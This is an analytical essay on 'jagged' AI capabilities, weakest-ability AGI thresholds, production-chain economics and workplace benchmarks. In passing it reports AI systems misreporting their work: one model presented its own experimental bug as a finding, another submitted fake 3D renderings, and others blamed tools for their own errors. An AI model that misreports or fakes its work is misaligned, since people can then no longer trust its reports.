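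This is thin evidence that models are becoming smoother, and Morris and colleagues offer it only to illustrate the method. The mathematics test has 15 questions, and a perfect score gives a z of 2.50. Gemini 3 Pro was already close to that ceiling, so the index would have fallen even if the model's real lead in mathematics had kept growing. The human baselines also differ. The mathematics scores are relative to people who enter a selective competition, so a z of zero is much harder to reach there than on the puzzles.

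### Four tests for one system

A public forecasting question shows how an all-must-pass threshold behaves over several years. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks forecasters for the date when a single system will have passed four tests:

- a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges talk to a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a machine;
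- the Winograd challenge, a set of language comprehension problems;
- the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam, with a score at the 75th percentile or better, working from images of the pages;
- the 1980s Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the system must learn to explore all 24 rooms from less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be unified. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that four separate programs bundled together would not count.

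When that post appeared, the forecast was 2036. By early 2025 the median had moved up to 2026, but it then moved later, to April 2027 in September 2025 and to 23 June 2028 on Metaculus by June 2026. Over almost the same months, the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 150 to 162.5. Models were getting better at nearly everything while the forecast date for their counting as weakly general moved 14 months further away. The median has since moved earlier again. In the latest available Metaculus listing, from the second half of 2026, the question is still open, the median is 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecasts runs from September 2026 to November 2029.

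The Atari game seems to be the only milestone left. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick posted that leading models had already met several of the question's milestones, and Blockchain News summarised the post as saying that only the game remained. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) had considered the Turing test the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent, a judge who is trying to expose the machine.

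The question can remain unresolved even if no model has tried Montezuma's Revenge and failed. To resolve it, somebody has to give the game to one system under the 100-hour limit, put the same system through the other three tests and publish the results. No developer appears to have reported doing so, and none has much commercial reason to. An evaluator who averages scores can estimate a missing one or leave it out, but under a rule that requires every ability to pass, a missing score prevents a positive verdict just as a failure would. Whether a system meets the threshold can then depend on which old tests people still bother to run.

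Forecasts for "everything" thresholds also depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts, researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at all tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance of the full automation of all occupations only by 2116. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) attributes the gap of about 70 years to "definitional choice alone", but the difference in definitions doesn't justify it. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the occupations date should be no later than the tasks date. More likely, the phrase "all occupations" led respondents to think of the one job that would take longest to automate. These forecasts predate the models of 2026 by three years and are now mostly of historical interest, but their inconsistency is a reason to distrust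 any precise date for when the last ability will pass.

### Finer lists and noisy tests

The minimum has a technical fault, in AI or any other field, because it depends on how finely the evaluator divides the components. If a component's score is the average of its parts' scores, splitting it into those parts can lower the minimum but never raise it, because the lowest of several numbers is never above their average. Suppose an evaluator splits the invented system's score of 0.3 for learning from experience into 0.5 for learning within a task and 0.1 for remembering last month's work. The system hasn't changed, but its minimum is now 0.1. If the evaluator keeps dividing until each component is one exam question, every person and every system that has ever made a mistake has a minimum of zero.

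A strongest-component rule has the opposite fault. If the system's score of 3 in mathematics is split into 4 for algebra and 2 for geometry, its highest score rises to 4 without any change in ability. Fixing the list of components before testing, with a reason for the size of each one, would remedy both faults. Legg's months-long search cannot use a fixed list, because its purpose is to find weaknesses that nobody had thought to list. The search is a good way to learn about a system but a poor way to compare two, since the better-studied one will look worse.

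Measurement error is a separate problem. Imagine a system exactly at human level on ten abilities. Each test result differs a little from the true value by chance, and the standard error describes the typical size of that difference. Some of the ten results will come out too high and some too low, and the minimum always picks out the lowest. If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the lowest of ten results is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true level. On a scale where human level is 100 and the standard error is 5, a fully human-level system would have a measured floor of about 92. The longer the list, the worse this becomes:

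| Abilities tested, all exactly at human level | Average error in the lowest score |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.56 standard errors |
| 5 | −1.16 |
| 10 | −1.54 |
| 100 | −2.51 |

The highest score is too high by the same amounts, so a rule based on the peak exaggerates.

The same effect applies to pass marks. A system with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 60% chance of passing all ten (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599). To have a 95% chance overall, it would need a 99.5% chance on each test. Similarly, if ten independent tests for dangerous abilities each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Both effects would be weaker if errors were correlated. If the system always passed or failed all ten tests together, its chance of passing them all would stay at 95%.

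This bias matters much less for a jagged system. The invented system's learning score is 0.9 below its next-lowest score, so with a standard error of 0.1, learning almost always measures lowest and the measured minimum is about right. The bias is larger when a system's scores are close together, as they may well be when a system is about to pass on every ability. An evaluator could then deny the label to a system that deserves it.

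Longer tests help, since quadrupling the number of questions roughly halves the standard error, but allowing a few failures helps more. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) describes a proposal by the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who chose ten very different tasks and counted success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. A system with a 95% chance of success on each of ten independent tasks completes at least eight about 99% of the time. However, a system can be hopeless at two of the tasks and still pass.

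### People fail the test too

A rule that sets the bar at the human median for every ability would fail most humans. If ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be at or above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in 11 would pass, assuming bell curves. The "median human" who reaches the 50th percentile at everything is a composite, like Good's cleverest person at each activity. Morris and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that people's abilities are jagged too, so they compare models with groups rather than individuals.

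Some researchers take this as a reason to drop generality altogether. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) contends that humans "do not satisfy any formal notion of generality" because they are adapted to a narrow range of tasks. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, use chess to reach the same conclusion. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best player in history, yet an ordinary computer program plays far better. They argue that Carlsen seems good at chess only because other humans are so bad at it, and that people do not notice how many other tasks they would be equally bad at. They want the field to aim for systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important people do.

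Others keep the word "general" but relax the requirement. Chen and co-authors argued in *Nature* in 2026 that generality does not require perfection, and concluded that AGI has already arrived. People still call a historian intelligent if he can't do long division, so a language model's odd failures should not disqualify it either. This is a good reply to the demand for no failures at all, but a weaker one to Legg's version, which covers only the tasks most people can do. Colleagues would think a historian who could not remember yesterday's conversation had a serious impairment, and GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory.

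Goldfeder and colleagues discuss another defence of human generality, from Hassabis and Elon Musk, who argue that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of any of these, and under realistic limits can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both sides agree that the capacity to learn matters more than the skills a system starts with. If they are right, the floor should apply to learning first, because a system that learns well can repair a weakness in cookery or geometry without waiting for its developers. The invented system's 0.3 in learning would then be a much stronger reason to withhold the label than a 0.3 in persuasion.

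### An early signal or a late one

Dominic Coey's essay *On Jaggedness* (2026) argues that relying on an AI system's weakest ability is "closer to the opposite of caution". When the weakest ability of a system with uneven abilities reaches human level, its average and best abilities will already be far beyond that level, so the weakest ability is a lagging indicator. Requiring every ability to pass can seem cautious because it resembles the minimax rule in statistics, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The essay disputes that this reasoning carries over to AI thresholds.

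The invented system's learning score has to rise from 0.3 to 1.0, a factor of 3.3, before the system passes. If its other abilities improve by the same factor, by then it will score 10 in mathematics, over 8 in hacking and 4 in persuasion. Anyone who waited for its weakest ability to pass before preparing for superhuman hacking would have started far too late.

Coey doesn't reject the minimum in every case. The worst case matters more where a single failure can be catastrophic, such as a chatbot contributing to a user's psychosis. The best case matters more where one success is enough, as in mathematics, where a single correct proof settles the problem. Both matter for a self-driving car, which needs better senses than a human driver's and must avoid mistakes no human driver would make. So whether using the minimum is cautious depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whether to let a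 system work unsupervised errs on the safe side by looking at its weakest relevant ability, but a government deciding when to prepare for AI-designed cyberattacks would err on the unsafe side by doing the same.

No one seems to have replied to Coey directly, but the DeepMind paper on jaggedness had taken a different view about three months earlier. Morris and colleagues regard a rising floor as a leading indicator of danger. They argue that catastrophic actions such as planning a biological attack rarely depend on one narrow skill, because the attacker has to combine reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field. A higher floor also provides "more fertile ground" for specialised abilities to develop. Systems whose floor stays at the Emerging level are less likely to have large effects, even if some of their abilities are impressive, because anything ambitious probably requires a minimum of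 memory or planning.

The two positions can be reconciled because Morris and colleagues mainly describe how the floor moves, while Coey mainly describes when it reaches human level. A rise from very poor to mediocre could give early warning of danger, even if the floor reaches human level years too late to serve as a warning. Morris and colleagues say that people who track only the floor could be surprised by sudden peaks, and that jagged systems might transform society long before every skill passes. Their claim that a higher floor makes dangerous peaks more likely is plausible, but they offer no data showing that one has preceded the other.

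How late the signal comes also depends on whether the gap is widening. Coey says it is, with the ceiling rising continuously and the floor still well below human level, but gives no measurements. The gap narrowed in the Gemini example, though two benchmarks cannot settle the question. If developers worked mainly on the invented system's learning, its learning score could reach 1.0 while its other scores barely changed, and the delay would be much shorter.

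AI systems may also never pass on every ability. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, replying to the essay that defines AGI as the absence of blatant deficiencies, expects even very capable systems to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb. Easwaran expects them to learn to work around those weaknesses, much as people turn on the lights before entering a dark room. The essay's own comparison to chimpanzees partly supports this view. Chimpanzees beat humans at a few specific mental tasks, but that stopped mattering long ago, and they now survive because humans let them. If AI could gain the same kind of advantage over people while still failing at a few things, a threshold that required every ability to pass would miss the event it was meant to mark.

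### What lags in late 2026

A current model's lowest benchmark score doesn't necessarily identify its weakest ability. AGI Society, which runs a research conference on AGI, compiled results for GPT-6 Astra after the announcements of September 2026. The scores range from 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of AI agents. Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, whose specialist questions span so many fields that no single person would come close to that score. That result can therefore be far above the human level, while a higher score on an easier test can be below it. Many proposed tests of general intelligence also had no results for Astra.

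The same compilation shows how a profile can mistakenly credit one system with another's abilities. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it. Crediting Astra with the whole achievement would be this mistake, which the Metaculus question rules out by requiring a single unified system.

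Long, open-ended activity is one plausible weak area. Astra got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour Minecraft test, but it lost hours to farming after an exploding monster set it back (Tom's Hardware, *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*). One forecaster had given an 80% chance that an AI would play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year (*hurtling through 2026*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 first completed Pokémon Red in May, in roughly 112,000 steps, but in August the forecaster wrote that the prediction seemed to have "already been falsified".

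Memory between steps may explain some of the remaining trouble. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, so whether this component counts as a weakness depends on the set-up.

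Making things up is the weakness critics name most readily. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, puts it first among the things that smart people can usually avoid and machines still can't. Levels of AGI treats the ability to ask for help when needed as essential, and a model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer will rarely do that.

A model's tendency to make things up is hard to score, because a model that declined every question would never do it. A guessing rate therefore only makes sense alongside the number of questions the model gets right. The rate can rank models, but it can't show which of them, if any, fall below the human level unless people answer the same questions.

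## How far one weak step holds back the whole

The invented system's score of 0.3 for learning from experience determines its overall score under a minimum but hardly affects it under a plain average. In real work, the damage a weak ability does depends on how the steps of a job fit together, and it can be calculated with standard models from engineering and economics.

### Steps that must all succeed

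In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch because a rubber seal, called an O-ring, had failed. The economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after the seal in 1993. In this model a job has n steps, and a mistake at any of them can ruin the result. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance that the whole job succeeds is

P = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

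where q₁ to qₙ are the chances of success at each step. With nine steps at 99.9% and one at 50%, the job succeeds 49.6% of the time. Making the nine good steps perfect would add less than half a percentage point. Raising the weak one from 50% to 60% would add almost ten points.

The same improvement adds far less when the other steps are unreliable. If each of the other nine steps succeeded only 80% of the time, raising the weak step from 50% to 60% would add 1.3 percentage points to the chain's success rate. Improving a weak step therefore helps more as the other steps get better, so the developers of a nearly complete system have a strong reason to work on whatever weaknesses remain.

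The geometric mean is calculated from this same product, and with test scores it lets a high score make up for a low one. In a chain of steps, strength at one step can rarely make up for weakness at another, because no probability can exceed 100%. A system with ten times an expert's skill has almost nothing to gain at a step that experts already get right 99.9% of the time.

The model overstates the damage when someone notices and repeats a failed step, or when a mistake spoils only part of the result. Kremer allowed for partial damage by treating q as the share of the product's value that remains after the step.

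### When people still do the rest

Often the weak step doesn't fail. It just stays slow, because people still do it. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run on many processors at once. Amdahl's law applies to any job in which one part gets faster and the rest does not:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose AI takes on work that used to fill 95% of the time, and people still do the rest at their old speed. If the AI is ten times as fast as people, the whole job goes 6.9 times faster. If it is a thousand times as fast, the job goes 19.6 times faster, and even if the AI's part becomes instant, the job goes only 20 times faster. Cutting the human share from 5% to 2.5% would double that limit to 40.

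The twentyfold gain assumes that everyone whose work AI has taken over moves to the work that remains. An office might have 19 engineers who draw up plans and one licensed engineer who spends all day signing them off. If AI draws the plans instantly and the 19 can get licences, the office produces 20 times as many signed plans. If they can't, it produces no more than before, although it costs much less to run.

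*The Shape of AI*, an essay by Ethan Mollick on One Useful Thing, describes how researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are large syntheses of medical studies, in two days instead of the roughly 12 work-years people would have needed. The model was more accurate than human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email other researchers for unpublished data, so an expert still had to handle those cases. Suppose the expert's work took 20 working days. At 250 working days a year, the whole job would shrink from 3,000 days to 22, making it about 136 times faster. Even if the model were instantaneous, the job would be only 150 times faster.

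Mollick's general rule is that "a system is only as functional as its worst components". The Cochrane example doesn't quite support a rule that strong, because the missing abilities prevented full automation but most of the gain in speed remained. Whether a weak component disqualifies a system therefore depends on whether the threshold is about replacing people or making them more productive.

Some bottlenecks lie outside the AI system. If AI found ten times as many promising drugs, clinical trials would still have to recruit patients and wait for results, and the American drug regulator would still require people to review the applications. Mollick writes that the bottleneck "migrates from intelligence to institutions". No capability profile includes such limits, so a system could pass every test of ability and still change medicine slowly.

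### How easily one kind of work replaces another

Amdahl's law covers work that people must do in fixed proportions. In many jobs, more of one thing can partly replace another, as when a company answers customers' questions with a better manual and needs fewer support staff. Economists describe these cases with the constant-elasticity production function. For two equally important tasks it is

Y = (½ × a^ρ + ½ × b^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

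Y is total output, and a and b are the amounts of each task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms switch between the tasks when their relative cost changes. When σ is 0.5, a 10% fall in the relative cost of machine work raises its use relative to human work by only about 5%.

Suppose AI multiplies the first task by 1,000 while the amount of the second stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Equivalent averaging rule | Output multiplied by |
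|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | Minimum | 1 |
| 0.5 | Harmonic mean | 2 |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 32 |
| 2 | Between geometric and arithmetic | 266 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | Arithmetic mean | 500 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even an infinite amount of the first task would only double output, but at 1 or above, increasing that task could raise output without limit.

The formula is the same as the power mean that Fourati used to combine test scores, with ρ in place of p. Amdahl's law is also a power mean, specifically a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of the two parts. The choice of averaging rule is therefore partly an empirical question about the work, although it looked like a matter of taste when the inputs were test scores. A plain average predicts a system's output well when a job's tasks can easily substitute for each other, and something close to the minimum does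 when they can't.

The invented system's average falls below the expert level when p drops below about −0.88, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.53. In their work on automation, Jones and Tonetti cite Alwyn Young's 2025 estimate that the elasticity between capital and labour is around 0.4 to 0.5. At those values the system scores between 0.76 and 0.94, so it is not superhuman. But Young's estimate covers machines and workers across whole industries. The elasticity between mathematics and learning within a single AI system could be higher or lower.

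How far one weak skill holds back the whole surely also varies from job to job. Suppose a job needs only software skills, where the system scores 2.5, and learning from experience, where it scores 0.3. If a score of 2.5 means two and a half times an expert's output and the elasticity is 0.5, the system outperforms the expert as long as learning makes up less than about 20% of the job. Learning may well be a smaller share than that for a contractor who writes one-off scripts, but it is probably a larger share for an engineer who looks after one company's code for years.

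### Weak links and economic growth

Economists who expect AI to raise growth only slowly often cite the history of computing. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), says a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. American growth stayed at about 2% a year over that period. Jones attributes this to weak links, tasks that limit output because doing more of the other tasks cannot make up for them. He writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people still have to decide which matrix to invert, even though computers invert matrices at enormous speed.

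In the production function, if software is 2% of an economy and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, an infinite supply of software makes the economy only about 2% richer.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019. They found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, but that bottlenecks might prevent this. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use American data to estimate how much the bottlenecks matter. In their model, a firm gives each task to machines or to people, whichever is cheaper. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, but tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution well below 1. Output would therefore still be limited by the last task even if the firm had an infinite amount of every other task.

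A firm switches a task to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving and people improve slowly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that within tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour. But better machines on a fixed set of tasks would not have achieved much. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, the country would have lost 87% of its growth between then and 2023 in total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of machines and workers doesn't explain. A summary of a talk by the two economists, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of all past growth to automation.

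These estimates depend on knowing which tasks firms automated in each year, and no statistical agency records that. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool for the dates, a step they call "heroic", and they warn that their numbers are preliminary.

They then ran the model forward under two assumptions:

- If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075.
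- If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060.

Infinite income is a property of the model's equations. Genewein and colleagues point out that growth of this kind in finite systems normally runs into limits long before the mathematical end point and flattens into an S-shaped curve. The timing is still informative, because in the model the explosion happens only once machines take over the last weak links, even though automation speeds up the discovery of ideas, which speeds up automation.

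Other economists' estimates for the near term differ widely. According to Jones and Tonetti, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points. Over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate would make the economy at most 1% larger, and theirs about 7% larger.

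### Replies to the weak-link argument

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists and AI researchers largely to how seriously each group takes weak links. Coey quotes forecasts from an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. But many people in AI companies expect large effects within years.

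Much of the dispute is about when automation will arrive. Jones and Tonetti accept that full automation would cause explosive growth, and Bayesian Investor's critical response, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts much of Jones's reasoning as sensible. But in Jones's fastest scenario growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, while the blog's forecast is at least 30%, because its author expects automation to come earlier. An economy doubles in a little under six years at 13%, and in about two years and eight months at 30%.

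Developers are likely to target the weak links because, as machines make most tasks cheap, the remaining human work becomes scarce and expensive, and automating it becomes more profitable. Genewein and colleagues expect this pressure on any cognitive task that still needs people. Mollick calls a weak link of this kind a "reverse salient", a term the historian Thomas Hughes used in his study of electrical systems for the one problem holding back a whole system. Poor image generation held back AI-made presentations in this way. Language models could already summarise a book, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. When Google's image model Nano Banana Pro became good enough to draw each slide as a picture, a whole category of work improved at once.

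Jones and Tonetti's model includes the incentive to automate expensive labour, so this reply doesn't refute it. But the reply does suggest that automation could suddenly speed up, and if it did, a forecast based on the average pace since 1950 would be too slow.

The other major uncertainty is the elasticity. Suppose AI makes 95% of an economy's work unlimited while people do exactly as much of the other 5% as before. Output can then rise by a factor of 7 if the elasticity is 0.4, by 20 if it is 0.5, and by 160,000 if it is 0.8. Letting people move into the remaining work would raise all three figures. Economists estimate elasticities from modest past changes in cost, and nobody knows whether the estimates hold when one kind of work becomes almost free, so a confident forecast in either direction isn't yet justified.

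### Growth rates as a threshold

Karnofsky defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a change comparable to the industrial revolution. A growth rate could make this definition precise, such as American output growing by 10% in a year. The economy reaches that rate by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, but not by 2075 in their slow one.

An outcome threshold is attractive because nobody has to choose a list of abilities or decide how much each counts. Businesses make that judgment when they decide what to use. A model that is brilliant but too unreliable to deploy adds little to output. If a cheap tool makes up for a model's worst weakness, the extra output appears in the statistics even if no evaluator thought to test the combination.

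But a growth threshold gives a very late warning. Companies take time to reorganise around a new technology, and statistical agencies then need months to measure the result and often revise it. Weak links add a longer delay. If growth takes off only after AI has taken over the last important tasks, the warning comes as late as it would from a weakest-component measure.

Growth figures also don't show what caused the growth. Guyana's economy grew by more than 30% in 2022 because it had started pumping oil. And no one can use a growth rate to judge a model before its release, since the model hasn't affected the economy yet.

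The delay is a particular problem for safety. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks", because breaking one link can be enough to cause great damage. Someone with a model that is superhuman at software engineering could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory while the model's weaknesses in other areas still kept economic growth at ordinary rates.

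### Whole tasks at a research group

Tests of complete pieces of paid work show the effect of weak steps sooner than growth statistics do. Epoch AI, which publishes the capabilities index, ran such a test on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would, plus a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

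Graders used the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls this "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or sent back any of the work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could generate, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. This error made the experiment's main conclusion worthless, though most of the experiment may have been competent.

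Hong (2026) got similar results in November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6.2 Astra's score is about the same. But Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Hong's tasks and Astra 65%, and no model met the employee standard on any task.

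The O-ring model shows how an AI model can meet 82% of requirements on average and still pass no tasks. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and the AI model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It then meets all 20, and so passes the task, only about 2% of the time. To pass half the time, it would need a 96.6% chance on each requirement. This is only a rough guide, because real requirements vary in difficulty and Hong and colleagues suspect that models earn many of their marks on the easy ones. Still, it suggests that the last stretch of improvement could matter more than all the progress before it. A model that improved from 82% to 97% would go from passing almost none of these tasks to passing about half.

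A model's attempt at a task can also be useful when it fails. If a person needs 30% of the usual time to check and repair the model's draft, then by Amdahl's law their output rises to just over three times its usual level. The employee standard requires that Epoch could do without the person, which is harder for a model to achieve than helping them.

Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing it makes the result look worse for AI than it is. If evaluators drop each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails. The test is also small and covers one organisation with demanding standards. It is good evidence that AI can score highly on benchmarks and still leave work unfinished, but much weaker evidence about what share of office work AI can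 do.

Mollick (2026), who had early access to Fable 5.2, reached a compatible verdict from personal use. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls the model "almost" an AGI, defined as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. The model still falls well short of human ability on parts of many tasks, but these gaps no longer come from simple errors or hallucinations and are harder to describe. The definition deliberately leaves out most actual jobs, because they involve many tasks besides using a computer.

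### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI developed the largest test of this kind, the Remote Labor Index. The original paper, *Remote Labor Index* (2025), argues that most benchmarks offer limited insight into automation because they test specialised skills in isolation. The index instead uses 240 real projects from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

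Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what the paid professional delivered. A project counts as automated if a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. One corrupt file or missing scene can therefore make the whole submission fail, much as one failed step can in a chain of steps. The index's automation rate is the share of all projects that pass, so an AI that fails at architecture still gets credit for succeeding at audio.

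| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus, the leader at launch in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5, July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 16.1% |

These figures come from the Center for AI Safety, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Scale's leaderboard lists Fable 5 at 15.8%. The July results predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the best current rate may well be higher.

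Better models account for only part of the increase. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July results, explains that the new agents worked in a loop, with a second AI inspecting each draft as a fussy client would and sending it back for repairs. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, compared with $50 for the other new models and $30 at the index's launch. American export controls interrupted Fable 5's evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. Even if it had failed the remaining 22, its rate would have been 14.6%, still far above its rivals' rates.

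At the launch of the index, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the failed projects, incomplete work in 35.7%, and technical problems such as corrupt or empty files in 17.6%. In 14.8%, the parts didn't match, as when a house changed shape from one view to the next. Some projects failed in several ways. A better file exporter might fix some of the technical failures, but not amateurish design. A project with two serious faults still fails if the developer fixes only one, so the automation rate can stay still while the agents' work improves. Scale therefore also publishes a relative score from side-by-side comparisons of the agents' work, which rose steadily even when almost no projects passed.

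The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human evaluators with AI ones, which overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate nearly threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings that an evaluator could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. Checking the work required much the same skills as doing it, so AI evaluators would have missed some of the weak steps the test was meant to find.

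The index leaves out physical labour, projects that need conversation with a client, and work whose success takes months to judge. Each project is also self-contained and starts with all the necessary files. An agent could forget everything after each job and do just as well on the next, so the invented system's score of 0.3 for learning from experience might barely affect its automation rate. An employer who kept it for a year, however, would notice how little it learned.

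## Working around a weak component

If the invented system learns slowly on the job, an employer can still get good work out of it. A colleague could remember how the company does things, or the system could keep notes. Its score for learning from experience would stay at 0.3 but might matter much less.

### Giving each step to whoever does it better

The essay *On Jaggedness* includes a small model of this arrangement. A job has n steps, and its output is the product of the productivity at each step, as in the O-ring chain. If dividing the job is cheap, each step goes to whoever does it better:

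output = max(h₁, a₁) × max(h₂, a₂) × … × max(hₙ, aₙ)

Here h is the human's productivity at a step and a is the AI's. Suppose a job has three steps, which call for mathematics, software and learning from experience. A top expert has h = 1 at every step, while the hypothetical AI system has a = 3, 2.5 and 0.3 respectively.

| Arrangement | Output |
|---|---|
| The expert does everything | 1 |
| The AI does everything | 2.25 |
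| Each step goes to whoever does it better | 7.5 |
| The same, but nobody can separate mathematics from learning | 2.5 |

In the last row, the AI's productivity on the combined step is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and the expert's is 1. The expert therefore does both parts, and the AI's mathematical ability goes unused.

Coey points out that many messy jobs are like this, and the best a manager can do is hand over whole bundles of tasks. Bundling mathematics with software would lose nothing, because the AI is strong at both. The losses come from bundles that mix tasks the AI does well with tasks it does badly. But today's jobs took shape before AI, and Coey expects strong incentives to divide them more finely, as well as new sequences made up only of steps that AI does well.

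Dividing a job between an AI and people also takes work. Coey calls the investment needed to confine an AI to chosen steps "scaffolding", and thinks little of it may be needed if the AI can tell when a person would do better. That is a demanding condition. If the invented system recognised its weak step only half the time, the average output of the three-step job would be about 4.9 instead of 7.5.

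The model also weights exceptional strengths generously, since a score of 3 in mathematics triples the output. If the scores were chances of success, none could exceed 1, and almost all of the team's advantage would come from covering the weak step.

### Tools, notes, people and specialist models

When ordinary software already has the missing ability, using it as a tool is usually the workaround that takes the fewest resources. Tools use some computing time, and they fail when the model can't operate them or doesn't notice that it is operating them badly. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk Toner gave in October 2025, includes two examples. A Gemini model that was selling merchandise online reported that the shop's publish button was broken, when the model was failing to click it correctly. A Claude model that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office sometimes made up its address on a payment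 app, so customers' money couldn't reach it. Newer models operate computers much better, but a tool still can't help a model that misdiagnoses its own mistakes.

Notes, databases and very long prompts work as an external memory, giving a model information from earlier work that it would otherwise lose. Reading the record takes more computation as it grows. An assistant that writes 10,000 words of notes a day and rereads them all each morning will have a million words to reread after 100 days. It could search the notes instead, but it would then need to search for the right thing.

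People can supply knowledge that nobody has written down. One of Toner's colleagues manages a research centre's finances through several awkward university websites. Some official guidance is out of date, so the colleague has to know whom to ask, whether to phone or email them, and how to stay on good terms with them. Toner doubts that anyone could easily paste all this into a prompt. But human help is slow, and by Amdahl's law the human share of the work limits how much the whole job can speed up.

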